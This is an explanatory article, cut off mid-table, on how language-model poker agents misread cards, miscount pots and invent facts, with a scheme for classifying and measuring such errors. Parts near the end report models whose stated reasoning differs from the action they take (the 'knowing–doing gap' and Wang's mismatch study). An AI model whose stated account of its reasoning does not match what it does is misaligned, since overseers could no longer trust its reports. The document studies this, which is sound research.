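# How language-model agents lose track of the game: state-tracking errors and invented facts in poker and other multi-turn tasks

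## The state of a poker hand and what it takes to track it

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) records a poker hand in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.3 held the ace of hearts and the six of spades, two cards of different suits, and justified a raise by the hand's "strong suited playability". This is a state-tracking error, a mismatch between the facts of a game and what a model states or acts on. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now play games, keep accounts and carry out software projects over many steps, and each decision depends on facts that earlier steps set or changed. Poker is well suited to studying these errors because an ordinary program, the game engine, deals the cards, applies the rules and holds the true state throughout, so a researcher can compare what a model wrote about a hand with what was true.

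### The agent and its prompt

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions. At each decision, the program writes a prompt, calls the model, extracts the chosen action from the reply and passes it to the game engine, which carries it out and returns the new situation. A poker agent may call the model once in a hand or eight times, depending on how often it has to act. Only text carries over from one call to the next, so anything the model is to take into account must be in the prompt or follow from what is there.

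Researchers vary widely in what they put in the prompt. Provost and colleagues at GTO Wizard, which makes poker-training software, had language models play against the company's own poker program. Their prompt contains nearly everything: the current betting round, the shared cards, the pot, both players' chips, the model's own cards, the legal actions, the smallest and largest permitted bet, and the sequence of actions so far. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave the model the current state as a block of structured data, with a field for the amount it had to pay to stay in, and told it to use no other information.

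*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle that gives the model a history instead. The history follows the text format of the online poker site PokerStars, which lists each player's starting chips and the cards, then gives each action its own line. The sample hand in the paper has no running pot, and the designers left the model to work out which actions are legal. The prompt also includes all the earlier hands of the same 100-hand episode, placed before the current one. Late in an episode, it therefore contains dozens of other pots, boards and pairs of cards, each correct for a hand that is over.

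Other agents keep the conversation history, so the model's earlier replies, including any claims about the game, become part of its next input. This history grows until it is truncated. One sample agent in *LLM Agents*, documentation from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC reasoning benchmarks, keeps at most ten messages.

### Heads-up no-limit hold'em

Most of this poker work uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means there are two players, and "no-limit" means a player may bet any amount up to their stack, which is all the chips they have left. Before any cards are dealt, one player puts in a small forced bet, called the small blind, and the other puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. The players are also called "the small blind" and "the big blind" after these bets, and they switch roles each hand.

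Each player then receives two private cards, and the first round of betting, called preflop, follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each of these three stages. The shared cards are called the board. If neither player has given up by the end of the fourth round, both show their cards, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two cards and the board wins the pot, which is all the chips bet during the hand.

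A player whose turn it is can fold, which gives up the pot; check, which passes without betting and is open only to a player who faces no bet; call, which matches the opponent's bet; or bet or raise, which sets a new amount for the opponent to match. A round ends once both players have acted and put in the same amount. Under the rules of Poker TDA (2026), a trade association for poker tournaments, the small blind in a two-player game acts first preflop and last in every later round. (The rules appendix by Provost and colleagues has the small blind act first after the flop as well, but the sample hand in their prompt follows the standard order.)

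The amount to call is what a player must add to match the opponent's bet. Pot odds compare that amount with the size of the pot. If the pot, including the opponent's bet, is P and the amount to call is C, then a call on the last betting round breaks even when the player wins C / (P + C) of the time. For example, a player who faces a bet of 50 into a pot of 100 pays 50 to compete for a final pot of 200, and needs to win one time in four to break even.

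In most of these experiments the stacks return to their starting size after every hand, so the results of one hand don't carry over to the next. This convention comes from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest for poker programs that ran until 2018. According to *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013), a player's legal choices within a round depend only on the chips the player has left, the size of the bet the player faces, and whether a check is allowed. Playing well also requires tracking the earlier betting, because it is the main evidence about the opponent's cards.

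### Shown, derived and concealed facts

The game state is everything true of the game at a given moment, whether or not a player can see it. For the agent, it contains three kinds of fact. Shown facts, such as the agent's own cards, are stated in the prompt. Derived facts follow from the rules and the record of play. For example, if the prompt lists every bet but not the pot, the agent can calculate the pot by adding the bets. Concealed facts, chiefly the opponent's two cards, are ones the agent cannot see and can only hold beliefs about.

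Much of the state of a poker hand can be worked out from its starting conditions and the actions taken. The Poker Hand History (PHH) format is a standard for storing hands in files that software can replay. According to PHH's *Required Fields*, a valid record of a no-limit hold'em hand needs the forced bets, the minimum bet, the starting stacks and an ordered list of actions, including the dealing of cards. It doesn't need the pot or the current stacks, because software can calculate both at any point in the hand. Even the player who took an action can be inferred. PHH includes the player in every action, with the warning that inferring this is difficult for people and machines alike. The notation that Provost and colleagues use leaves the player out, so a reader has to know the order of play to tell who made a given raise.

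The rank of a finished hand also has to be derived, and people make mistakes with it too. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), a paper on guiding language models with rules written by poker experts, describes a player with a four and a seven on a board of 5-4-3-4-3 as holding three fours. The player has a full house of three fours and two threes. The paper gives all seven cards correctly but misapplies the rule for ranking them.

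Whether a fact is shown or derived depends on the prompt, not the game. A model playing against GTO Wizard's program is shown the pot, but a model playing on Kaggle has to derive it. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* includes the amount to call in the state, while the prompt of Provost and colleagues, though otherwise fuller, has no field for it. Programmers of conventional poker software had to handle the same bookkeeping. In *How do I get blind and stack sizes from the ACPC server?*, Steve (2017) asked how a program in the Annual Computer Poker Competition could learn the stacks. Eric Jackson, who wrote the poker program Slumbot, answered that the server does not send them. A program had to know the starting stacks and blinds in advance and calculate the current stacks by subtraction.

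The agent reads shown facts and must carry them over from the prompt unchanged. It updates derived facts by applying each action in turn to the running figures. It infers concealed facts by weighing what the opponent might hold, given the opponent's actions. Reading and updating have right answers that the engine can confirm. Inferences vary in quality, and even a player who infers well will often be wrong about the opponent's cards. A poor estimate of the opponent's hand, or a poor choice made from correct facts, is a judgement error and falls outside state tracking.

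Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, express the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. In slightly simplified notation, the state at time t is

sₜ = (pₜ, c, d),

where pₜ is the public information (the board and the betting), c the agent's own cards and d the opponent's. The agent receives only the observation oₜ = (pₜ, c). Its history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far,

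hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ),

and a template f turns that history into the prompt f(hₜ), from which the model produces its next action. The belief is then a probability for each pair of cards the opponent might have, given the history:

bₜ(d) = P(d | hₜ).

On the river, this belief covers 990 possible pairs of hole cards, a figure that follows from Johanson's counts of the possible deals. Each pair corresponds to a different game state, and the agent cannot tell these states apart. Game theorists call such a group of states an information set. A strategy can depend only on the information set, not on which state in it is the true one.

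When the opponent acts, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possible hand by the chance that the opponent would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to sum to one. If a large bet on the river is three times as likely from a full house as from a single pair, the bet triples the odds of the full house against the pair. The calculation needs the correct history, so inferring depends on reading and updating, but neither of those depends on inferring.

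The notation also helps to locate a state-tracking error. The engine supplies o and h correctly, so the error must come from how the model interprets the text f(h). A model that mistakes its own cards in effect computes a belief and a plan for a history h′ that never took place, and all its reasoning from there may be sound.

### One hand as a ledger

Provost and colleagues' prompt includes a sample hand history that is short enough to follow chip by chip. The blinds are 50 and 100, and each player starts with 20,000. In their notation, "b" followed by a number means a bet or raise to that total within the current round, "c" means a call, and "k" means a check. The preflop actions are b200, b800, c; the flop actions are k, b1600, c; and the turn actions are k, k. Both players also check the river in the original hand, but suppose the big blind bets 2,400 there instead.

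| Action | Chips added | Pot | Small blind's stack | Big blind's stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players post the blinds | 50 and 100 | 150 | 19,950 | 19,900 |
| Preflop: small blind raises to 200 | 150 | 300 | 19,800 | 19,900 |
| Big blind raises to 800 | 700 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 19,200 |
| Small blind calls | 600 | 1,600 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Flop: big blind checks | 0 | 1,600 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
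| Small blind bets 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 17,600 | 19,200 |
| Big blind calls | 1,600 | 4,800 | 17,600 | 17,600 |
| Turn: both players check | 0 | 4,800 | 17,600 | 17,600 |
| River: big blind bets 2,400 | 2,400 | 7,200 | 17,600 | 15,200 |

The small blind now has to call 2,400 to compete for a final pot of 9,600, and so needs to win a quarter of the time to break even. GTO Wizard's prompt would give this player two correct pot sizes, 4,800 for the chips from completed rounds and 7,200 for all the chips committed. It would not list the 2,400 separately, so the player would have to find it in the last entry of the history or subtract one pot size from the other.

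No chips enter or leave during a hand, so the pot and the two stacks must sum to 40,000 in every row. In the last row, 7,200 + 17,600 + 15,200 = 40,000.

The third row is easy to misread. When the big blind raises to 800, that is the player's total for the round. It is 600 more than the small blind's 200, and the big blind puts in 700 more chips, having already posted 100. A reader who takes "raise to 800" as "raise by 800" puts the total at 1,000 and, after the call, the pot at 2,000 instead of 1,600. This ambiguity is an old one in poker, and the Poker TDA rulebook resolves it: without other clarifying information, "raise" and an amount together mean the total bet. The format that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use gives both the increase and the total, as in "raises 4 to 6". This makes the total clear, but the number of chips added can still differ from both figures. In their sample hand,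 the player puts in five chips, having already posted a small blind of one.

A second error is omitting an action. An agent that omits the big blind's call on the flop will count the pot as 3,200 instead of 4,800 on the river. The wrong total looks plausible because it was the correct pot just before the call.

The 40,000 check misses both errors if the agent carries them through consistently. With the raise misread, each stack falls to 19,000 after the preflop round, and 2,000 + 19,000 + 19,000 is still 40,000. With the call forgotten, the sum at the river is 3,200 + 17,600 + 19,200, which is also 40,000. The check does catch one-sided entries. For example, if a call leaves the big blind's stack but never reaches the pot, the sum is 38,400. Checking that both players have contributed equally when a round closes exposes the forgotten call (2,400 chips from one player, 800 from the other)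 but not the misread raise. Finding the misread raise requires comparing the agent's figure with the engine's. Until then, the agent calculates pot odds from the wrong pot and uses them to decide whether to call or fold.

### Misreading is not forgetting

When the prompt contains the whole current state, an agent that gets one of its facts wrong has misread the state rather than forgotten it. The six of spades in the opening example was in the prompt when the model made its decision, and a player's own cards never change during a hand, so the model had no update to miss. Writers on the subject often blur this distinction. Provost and colleagues take the suit mistakes as evidence that models "struggle with the precise state tracking required for sound strategy", which suggests that the models lost track of events. Li and colleagues describe a similar mistake more accurately, as a failure at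 "correctly reading the game state".

The suit mistakes look like misreadings of card notation. In all five examples that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade, abbreviated "s". In poker shorthand, a final "s" on a hand means "suited", so dropping one letter from "Ah6s", the ace of hearts and six of spades, gives "A6s", an ace and a six of the same suit. Five selected examples cannot establish a cause, but they suggest that the mistakes come from the notation rather than from a loss of information over time.

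Dai and colleagues' category of "factual misunderstanding" includes errors about hand strength, pot odds and the opponent's likely cards, so it mixes arithmetic on derived facts with estimates about concealed ones. In their example, GPT-4o called a king and a ten weak and preferred to fold, although the hand wins about 60 per cent of the time. The model identified its cards correctly but misjudged their strength, and a clearer display of the cards would not have changed that judgement.

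Some agents do have a memory problem in the strict sense. If a program keeps only the last ten messages, as the sample agent from ARC Prize does, a fact that appeared once and early can drop out of the prompt, and the model can't recover it by reading more carefully. A full betting history leaves nothing out, but it may not state the current pot, so the model has to compute it. Suppose an agent on the river reports a pot of 3,200 when the pot is 4,800. If its prompt states the pot, the agent failed to copy a number. If the prompt gives only the betting, the mistake could have happened at any of the earlier actions, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

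## Recorded errors and how to classify them

To classify a wrong statement about a hand, a researcher needs the agent's text, the prompt it answered and the record of play. The table sorts state-tracking errors into five types by how these three conflict. An error of any type can be a hallucinated game fact, because the agent can assert it in its text.

| Error | What the agent does | How to recognise it |
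|---|---|---|
| Misread fact | States a fact differently from the prompt that prints it | The prompt has another value |
| Missed update | Gives a value that a later action or card has changed | The value was right earlier in the hand |
| Arithmetic slip | Combines correct entries into a wrong figure | The agent's own entries give a different result |
| Invented fact | Asserts something with no basis in the prompt or the record | Nothing in either corresponds to it |
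| Rule error | Applies a rule of the game wrongly to correct facts | The facts match, but the engine would rule otherwise |

### One hand with the model as dealer

In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* (2025), the forecaster and poker player Nate Silver asked OpenAI's o3 model to simulate and narrate a hand of hold'em with eight players, each starting with $5,000. The blinds were $5 and $10, and one player added a straddle, an optional third blind, of $25. The model dealt the cards, made every player's decisions and kept track of the money. There was no game engine, so Silver had to check each statement against the model's own earlier text.

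Some errors give a figure from the wrong point in the hand. In one example, three players, whom the model named Kat, Rob and Grace, each put in $650 before the flop. Nobody bet on the flop or the turn. On the river Grace bet $500 and the other two called. The model then reported that Kat had lost $650, her total before the river, although she had put in $1,150 by the end. Silver also found the opposite mistake in his tests: ChatGPT sometimes deducted bets from a player's stack before the player had made them.

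The pot was wrong for another reason. Grace's $650 already included her $25 straddle, but the model added the straddle again, making the total $25 too high. This is an arithmetic slip because each entry was correct.

At the showdown, the model made a rule error. The board was Q-Q-4-4-5. Kat held two nines, so her queens and nines beat Grace's ace-two and Rob's ace-king, which each made queens and fours with an ace. The model split the pot between Grace and Rob instead of awarding it to Kat. When Silver asked o3 only whether two nines or ace-two wins on that board, it answered correctly. The model could apply the rule to an isolated question but failed to do so partway through a longer task.

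Silver next asked ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which spends more computation on each answer, to play out eight hands. It did better but still got the stacks wrong repeatedly. In the eighth hand it invented a flush draw in spades (four spades with a chance of a fifth), which changed how the players bet.

An error is clearly a misread fact only if the prompt printed the fact, and Silver's prompt did not print any cards. A clear case comes from GTO Wizard's benchmark, where GPT-4 held the eight of clubs and the seven of spades. The prompt included the seven, but GPT-4 called its hand "86s", an eight and a six.

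Some errors fit more than one row of the table. Dai and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on expert poker play and then examined its reasoning in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. In one case the model recommended calling as the optimal action, although calling was not legal according to the prompt. The model may have made a rule error, or it may have misread the legal actions printed in the prompt. Which of these happened can't be determined from its reply.

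### Bad decisions from correct facts

The worst decision in Silver's simulated hand was a judgement error. Before the flop, after three opponents had raised, Grace called another $625 with the ace of diamonds and the two of clubs. According to Silver, a solver, which is a program that computes near-optimal play, would continue with little besides two aces and a few bluffs, and would raise with all of them. The model had Grace's cards and the amount she had to call right, so perfect state tracking would not have prevented the error.

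GPT-4o's judgement that a king and a ten were weak belongs in the same category, although Dai and colleagues label it a "factual misunderstanding". The program that calculates their figure of 60 per cent needs an assumption about the opponent's hidden cards. King-ten wins roughly 60 per cent of the time against random cards, but an opponent who has just raised is unlikely to hold random cards. The engine needs no such assumption to refute a claim that the king is a queen.

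Dai and colleagues also describe a "knowing–doing gap", in which a model acts against its own correct reasoning. This is a different error from a wrong fact or a poor evaluation. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, correctly reasoned that a ten and a three were weak and that folding was best, and then raised. When classifying errors, an action that makes no sense for the cards therefore isn't proof that the model had the cards wrong.

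In chess, losing track of the position tends to show up as illegal moves, while misjudging it shows up as poor legal moves. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) reports that language models periodically lose track of the board and forfeit games through illegal moves, while the quality of their moves is mediocre rather than terrible. The five highest accuracy scores range from 0.66, for Claude Fable 5, to 0.74, for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The document concludes that the models' weakness is in tracking the position, not in evaluating a position they have tracked correctly. The contrast is suggestive, but such accuracy scores usually cover only legal moves, so they may over-represent positions that were easy to track.

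State-tracking errors are harder to detect in poker than in chess. A chess player who misremembers where a bishop is will sooner or later try to move it from an empty square, which is illegal. A poker player may legally bet with any two cards, so an agent that is wrong about its hand can keep playing without making an illegal move. Unless the agent also writes down its reasons, the mistake may leave no sign.

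### What the GTO Wizard benchmark recorded

Provost and colleagues required the models to give one or two sentences of reasoning with each action. Their prompt also stated the cards and the board, so the models could have copied the facts discussed below from it.

The most common mistake was misjudging whether the hole cards were suited. GPT-5.3, the strongest model tested, did this in about 2 per cent of its hands. Most of these errors began before the flop and lasted for the rest of the hand. Every model that Provost and colleagues tested made them. The persistence is more surprising than the rate, because the prompt showed the cards again at each decision.

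Other replies named the wrong cards. GPT-4 held the king of spades and the four of hearts on a board of 2-6-5-5-5. It described the board as "five-of-a-kind" and concluded that the two players would split the pot whatever they held. The model misread two shown facts by treating the two and the six as fives. It also made a rule error, since a deck has only four fives. Its conclusion was wrong because it actually had three fives with a king, which loses to an opponent with any ace or any pair.

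Claude Opus 4.5 held the nine of diamonds and the seven of spades. The first four board cards were the eight of diamonds, four of clubs, three of spades and king of spades, but the model listed the king of diamonds instead of the eight. This error put a pair of kings on the board and changed the model's account of what both players might hold. It considered a bluff that would represent a third king, but decided to check, partly because the board had "paired Kings".

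The same reply contains another error. The model claimed that a six would complete a gutshot, a draw that needs one particular rank to make a straight. With those four board cards, a six would not make a straight, because the nine, eight and seven need two more cards. Provost and colleagues print a fifth board card, the five of diamonds, and with that card a six would make a straight. But the reply refers to a river card still to come. Either the five had not been dealt and the model invented the draw, or the five had been dealt and the model treated the deal as unfinished. The example does not give the betting round, which would show which error occurred.

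It is easier to tell when in the hand Gemini 3 Pro altered the board. The model held the king and two of clubs, and the flop was the five of spades, queen of spades and jack of clubs. It wrote the flop as "QsQsJc", turning the five into a second queen of spades. Provost and colleagues again print five board cards, but Gemini discusses a three-card board and a flush that needs two more clubs, so they seem to have printed the board as it stood at the end of the hand. That makes an invented draw the more likely explanation in Claude's case. Gemini also claimed a gutshot, which needs one card to complete a straight, but its king, queen and jack needed two.

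A simple program could catch some of these errors without knowing the true cards, because no deal can contain five fives or two queens of spades. Claude's king of diamonds makes a possible board, so detecting that error requires a comparison with the real one.

### A possible cause in the card notation

The suit errors may occur because models confuse the "s" of a final spade with the "s" for "suited". Provost and colleagues do not propose this explanation. It is an inference from the final spade in all five of their printed examples, and it could be tested.

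Only spades can cause this confusion. The letters for clubs, diamonds and hearts have no second meaning in the shorthand, and the shorthand for an unsuited hand ends in "o", which doesn't stand for any suit. The notation should therefore lead models to mistake unsuited hands for suited ones, but never the reverse. All five examples go in that direction. So does GPT-4's "86s", which Provost and colleagues list as a card error. The hand was 8c7s, and the model both changed the seven to a six and added the "s" that marks a suited hand. But Provost and colleagues also report models mistaking suited hands for unsuited ones, which must have some other cause.

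The printed hands put the higher card first, so a spade in second place means that the lower card is a spade. There are 78 ways to choose two different ranks, and if the lower card is a spade, the higher card of an unsuited hand can be any of the three other suits. That gives 78 × 3 = 234 of the 1,326 possible hands, or about 17.6 per cent of deals. It is exactly a quarter of unsuited hands of two different ranks. If suit had nothing to do with the errors, five such hands drawn at random would all have a spade in second place about once in a thousand times.

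However, Provost and colleagues chose which examples to print rather than drawing them at random, and a reply containing "A6s" makes a clear illustration. Even if the notation caused every suit error, an error rate of 2 per cent across all holdings would mean that it caused errors in only about one in nine of the hands at risk.

Some of the supposed errors may not be false beliefs. Three of the five replies call the hand "suited", but the other two only use shorthand. GPT-5.3 wrote that "Q9s" had "strong playability", which could describe either version of the hand. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote "K9s" on the river, when the board had two spades and no more than two cards of any other suit, so nobody could have a flush. Both models may just have abbreviated the cards they were given. If the count of 2 per cent includes replies like these, it overstates how often the model was wrong about its suits.

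A researcher could test this explanation by dealing the same hands twice, once with "s" for spades and once with "♠" or the full word, and comparing the replies. If the notation is responsible, the errors should cluster on hands with a low spade in the first version and largely disappear in the second. It would be easier to check in the existing logs whether models mislabel Qd9s more often than Qd9h, a hand of identical strength before the flop.

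### Faults in the test itself

The harness, meaning the program and prompt through which a researcher runs a model, can also contain mistakes. The sample hand history in the benchmark's prompt, which a model may take as a guide to the format, shows an impossible hand. It ends with three checks on the river, but with two players the second check ends the round. The explanation below the history mentions only that both players checked.

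The paper's rules appendix and its sample hand differ on who acts first after the flop, and this affects how to read one of the printed examples. In the "K9s" hand, Claude Opus 4.5 was the big blind on the river and wrote that the action had been "checked to me". Under the usual rule, the big blind acts first, so no one could have checked yet and the model invented an opponent's action. Provost and colleagues present the reply as a suit error and do not mention the check. If their engine follows the appendix instead, the model was right about the check, and the sample hand in its prompt describes the wrong order.

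The example does not include the action history that would settle the matter. These faults do not explain the suit and card errors, since the cards in the prompt were still correct, but they do affect any count of errors about the betting. A researcher cannot mark a model wrong about whose turn it is unless the harness is consistent about whose turn it is.

### Cases reported at second hand

Li and colleagues cite the benchmark paper for a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held the four of hearts and the seven of spades but wrote that it had "QKo", an unsuited king and queen. Neither card it held resembles a king or queen, so a slip of notation does not explain the error. However, the hand is not among the four card errors printed in the benchmark's appendix. The closest is Opus 4.5's imagined pair of kings, which shares the phrase "complete air with no pair" but has a different hand and board.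 The example may come from another version of the paper or from its logs. Until someone locates the original reply, it is weaker evidence than the printed cases.

Li and colleagues give the board as 5-4-3-4-3, but the quoted reply lists only four cards and wrongly gives the five as a diamond instead of a heart. If Li and colleagues printed the final board, as Provost and colleagues seem to have done, then the decision came on the turn. That would explain their apparent mistake in describing the player as holding three fours, because the player had three fours on the turn and made the full house only with the last card.

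PokerBattle, an online tournament, produced similar complaints on a larger scale. Nine language models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played no-limit hold'em against one another for five days, nearly 4,000 hands each, and the organisers logged the reasoning behind every decision. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who had founded a language-model lab, analysed the logs. According to Marco van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, she found that some models misstated their own hands, misread the board or described bet sizes incorrectly, and then used these mistakes to justify aggressive play.

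The tournament's program showed each model its cards and the stacks whenever it had to act, so a model that misstated its hand had misread information it was given, as in GTO Wizard's tests. Silver, by contrast, had left the bookkeeping to o3. Van der Hoeven's summary supports the claim that these mistakes occurred in ordinary play between models, but it gives no error counts or example hands, so it can't be used to estimate how often they occurred.

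A bluff is a bet with a weak hand, meant to make a better one fold. Livschitz found that many apparent bluffs came from misread hands or wrong assumptions about the chance of winning. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* also attributes many of the bluffs to misread hands. Meta's Llama 4 occasionally acted as if it had a strong hand when it did not. The engine's log records a large bet with poor cards whether the model planned a bluff or misread its hand, so a researcher needs to know how the model read its hand to classify the bet.

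## Measuring how often an agent has the facts wrong

The recorded cases show that agents misstate cards, boards and pots, but hardly any show how often. The main exception is that Provost and colleagues found GPT-5.3 mistook the suits in about 2 per cent of its hands. That figure covers one fact and one model. To measure other errors or other models, a researcher compares the game engine's record with the agent's record of the same moment, over many decisions.

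### Comparing the agent with the engine

The engine logs the true state each time the agent has to act: the agent's cards, the board, the betting round, the pot, both stacks, the amount to call and the legal actions. The log must also include the agent's raw reply and the exact prompt. The prompt shows whether the agent could have copied a fact or had to derive it.

The researcher then obtains the agent's version of the same facts and converts both versions to the same definitions and units. In the hand traced earlier from GTO Wizard's prompt, the pot on the river is 4,800 without the current round's bet and 7,200 with it. An agent that gives one figure when the log has the other is not wrong, nor is an agent that gives its stack of 17,600 as 176 big blinds.

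Next, a program compares the two versions field by field. Suppose the small blind in that hand gives the amount to call as 2,400, its own stack as 17,600 and the pot as 5,600. The first two are right, but the pot is 1,600 too low. That is the size of the big blind's call on the flop, so the agent probably left that call out. A single pass or fail for the whole state would not have shown the likely cause of the error.

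A whole-state score is also much stricter than a score for each field. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained small neural networks to read a list of chess moves and give the full position after every move. They describe a position with 75 fields and count it as wrong if any field is wrong. A network that got each field right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would still get about 7 per cent of positions wrong.

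The last step is to report error rates by kind of fact and by turn. Rates by turn can be misleading because the agent's own choices affect which hands reach the later rounds. Suppose an agent mistakes 2 per cent of its hands for suited ones and always plays those, but folds half of the others before the flop. The mistaken hands then make up 3.9 per cent of the hands that reach the flop, although the agent has made no new mistakes. A researcher can avoid this by showing every agent the same hands and recording its answers without letting its choices change the play.

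### Four sources for the agent's version

| Source | What it misses |
|---|---|
| State questions with exact answers | Facts nobody asked about, and whether the agent used the right fact when it acted |
| Labelled fields in each reply | Facts without a field, and how the agent would have played without the fields |
| Claims extracted from free reasoning | Facts the agent relied on but did not write down |
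| A second model as judge | Errors that the judge overlooks, and often which fact was wrong |

Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *GAMEBoT*, tested 17 language models in eight games. The prompt told each model to answer two or three questions about the state of the game, in a fixed format, before choosing a move. A program worked out the correct answers from the true state. One of the two hold'em questions listed the winning chances of various starting hands, and the model had to find its own hand in the list. The other, used from the flop onwards, asked for the rank of the model's best five-card hand, such as two pair or a flush.

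GPT-4o picked the right winning chance 95 per cent of the time and the right hand rank 75 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 92 and 44 per cent, so it could usually find its cards in a list but often could not say what hand they made with the board. GPT-4o mini had the opposite pattern, with 54 and 72 per cent. These models date from 2024 and the scores are out of date, but asking separate questions still shows where a model is weak. Neither question covered the pot, the stacks or the betting, and the prompt restated the cards and chip counts at every turn.

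A fixed answer format can itself cause errors. In Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 drew a match with OpenAI's o1-preview, eight games to eight. Yet on the questions it scored 0.18 and o1-preview scored 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false answers. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 kept hesitating and reassessing, and often failed to give its answers in the required form. An evaluation should count right, wrong and missing answers separately, because a missing answer doesn't show that the agent has the board wrong.

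Labelled fields work similarly, except that the agent fills them in as a regular part of its reply. An agent that uses software tools already produces such fields. The poker agent in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* described its situation to a solver before acting and sometimes gave the wrong private or shared cards. A researcher can compare those inputs with the engine's log without adding anything to the prompt.

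An agent's free reasoning can also be checked without asking it an extra question, but someone first has to find the factual claims in it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) had a language model pick out the moves mentioned in another model's reasoning about chess, and measured how many of them were legal. Checking moves against the current board can overcount errors, because a player who thinks two moves ahead will name moves that only become legal later. The same problem arises in poker when a model writes about the hand it would have if a king came on the turn.

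*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used a rule-based program to find the moves that models had considered in a board game by searching their reasoning for coordinates. The program recovered 97 per cent of the coordinates that human readers had marked, but it extracted an average of 18.1 coordinates per text, while the readers had marked only 6.3 moves. Most of the extra coordinates came from passages in which the model was describing the board. A study of state tracking would need to keep those descriptions and discard the imagined moves, but a simple pattern search can't tell them apart.

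A common compromise is to have a model extract the claims and ordinary code check whether they are true. *TurnFlow* (2026), a test in which models talk with a simulated user who reveals requirements over several turns, does this for its 490 scenarios. The model can still misquote a claim when extracting it.

A language model acting as judge has to decide whether an agent has the facts wrong. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a study of the card game Hanabi, used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge how well two models, one of them o4-mini itself, tracked the state of the game. Judges are especially unreliable when errors are rare. Suppose an agent is wrong in 2 per cent of its decisions, and the judge catches nine in ten of these but also flags 2 per cent of the correct ones. The judge will report an error rate of 3.8 per cent, and more than half of the errors it reports will be false. Exact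 software should therefore check claims about any fact stored in the game engine, and the judge should check only claims worded too loosely for a program to match.

### Asking a copy of the conversation

Asking an agent about the game state can change how well it tracks that state. If the agent is asked for the size of the pot, its answer stays in the transcript, and at its next decision it can read the figure instead of working it out. This may correct an error that was about to affect play, or carry a wrong answer into later decisions.

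In GAMEBoT, GPT-4o played noughts and crosses against itself, and the side whose prompt included the questions won 18 of 20 games against the side whose prompt asked only for a move. The prompt with the questions also contained strategic advice, so the questions may explain only part of the advantage, but a researcher can't assume that adding them leaves play unchanged.

The remedy is to ask the question in a copy of the conversation. At a decision, the program sends the conversation to the model once with the usual request for an action, and once with the state question instead. It records the answer to the state question, discards that copy, and continues the game from the original. Because only text carries over between calls, the one extra call doesn't affect the live game.

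Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, used a separate call of this kind to study concealed facts. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five small games, including two miniature forms of poker. After each action, the researchers gave the model the same state and memory in a second call, without revealing the action, and asked what it believed the opponent was hiding. The models' actions were the best response to the stated belief 39 to 53 per cent of the time. Random choices would have been the best response 36 to 38 per cent of the time.

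In that comparison, the belief prompt told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent, but the action prompt didn't describe an opponent. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in wording could cause a mismatch. The same problem can affect state questions, so the two copies should be identical up to the final request.

Even with identical copies, a right answer doesn't prove that the agent acted on the right fact. Asking a model whether its cards are suited prompts it to check the suits, which it may not do when choosing a bet. Questioning copies may therefore understate the errors that affect play. Comparing the copies' answers with the claims in the live replies helps, because a model that names its suits correctly when asked but calls the same offsuit hand "suited" in its reasoning has a different problem from one that gets both wrong.

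An agent can also score well without reading anything. Of the 1,326 possible starting hands, 1,014 are unsuited, so a model that always answers "unsuited" is right 76 per cent of the time. Kingston and colleagues looked for this kind of constancy in the models' actions by comparing each model with a near-optimal reference strategy in every pairing of a game and an opponent. In 10 of the 38 pairings where the reference varied its action with the state, the model's action never did. They withheld 57 of their 180 belief scores, mostly because they could not tell from the run whether the model was responding to the state at all.

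Their results also depended on the sampling settings and the prompt. In a slightly larger set of 46 pairings, the number in which the action never varied fell from 16 to 5 when they added a little randomness to the models' choice of words. Two of the models had also produced very different results in the simplest poker game with an earlier version of the prompt. An error rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt and sampling settings, and anyone reporting the rate should specify all three.

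### Wang's study of stated reasoning and action

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows how much the extraction method can matter. Four copies of the same model, each with a different system prompt, played 200 hands of hold'em against each other. Wang ran this experiment once each with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Stacks reset to 1,000 big blinds after every hand. At each decision, the prompt listed the cards, the board, the pot, the amount to call, the stacks and the legal actions.

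One of the four prompts told the model to reason step by step, state its decision on a labelled line, and then give the action in a form the engine could execute. Wang used two programs to measure how often the stated decision differed from the executed one. The first searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The second read the labelled line.

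| Model | Mismatches, free text | Replies it could read | Mismatches, labelled line | Replies it could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
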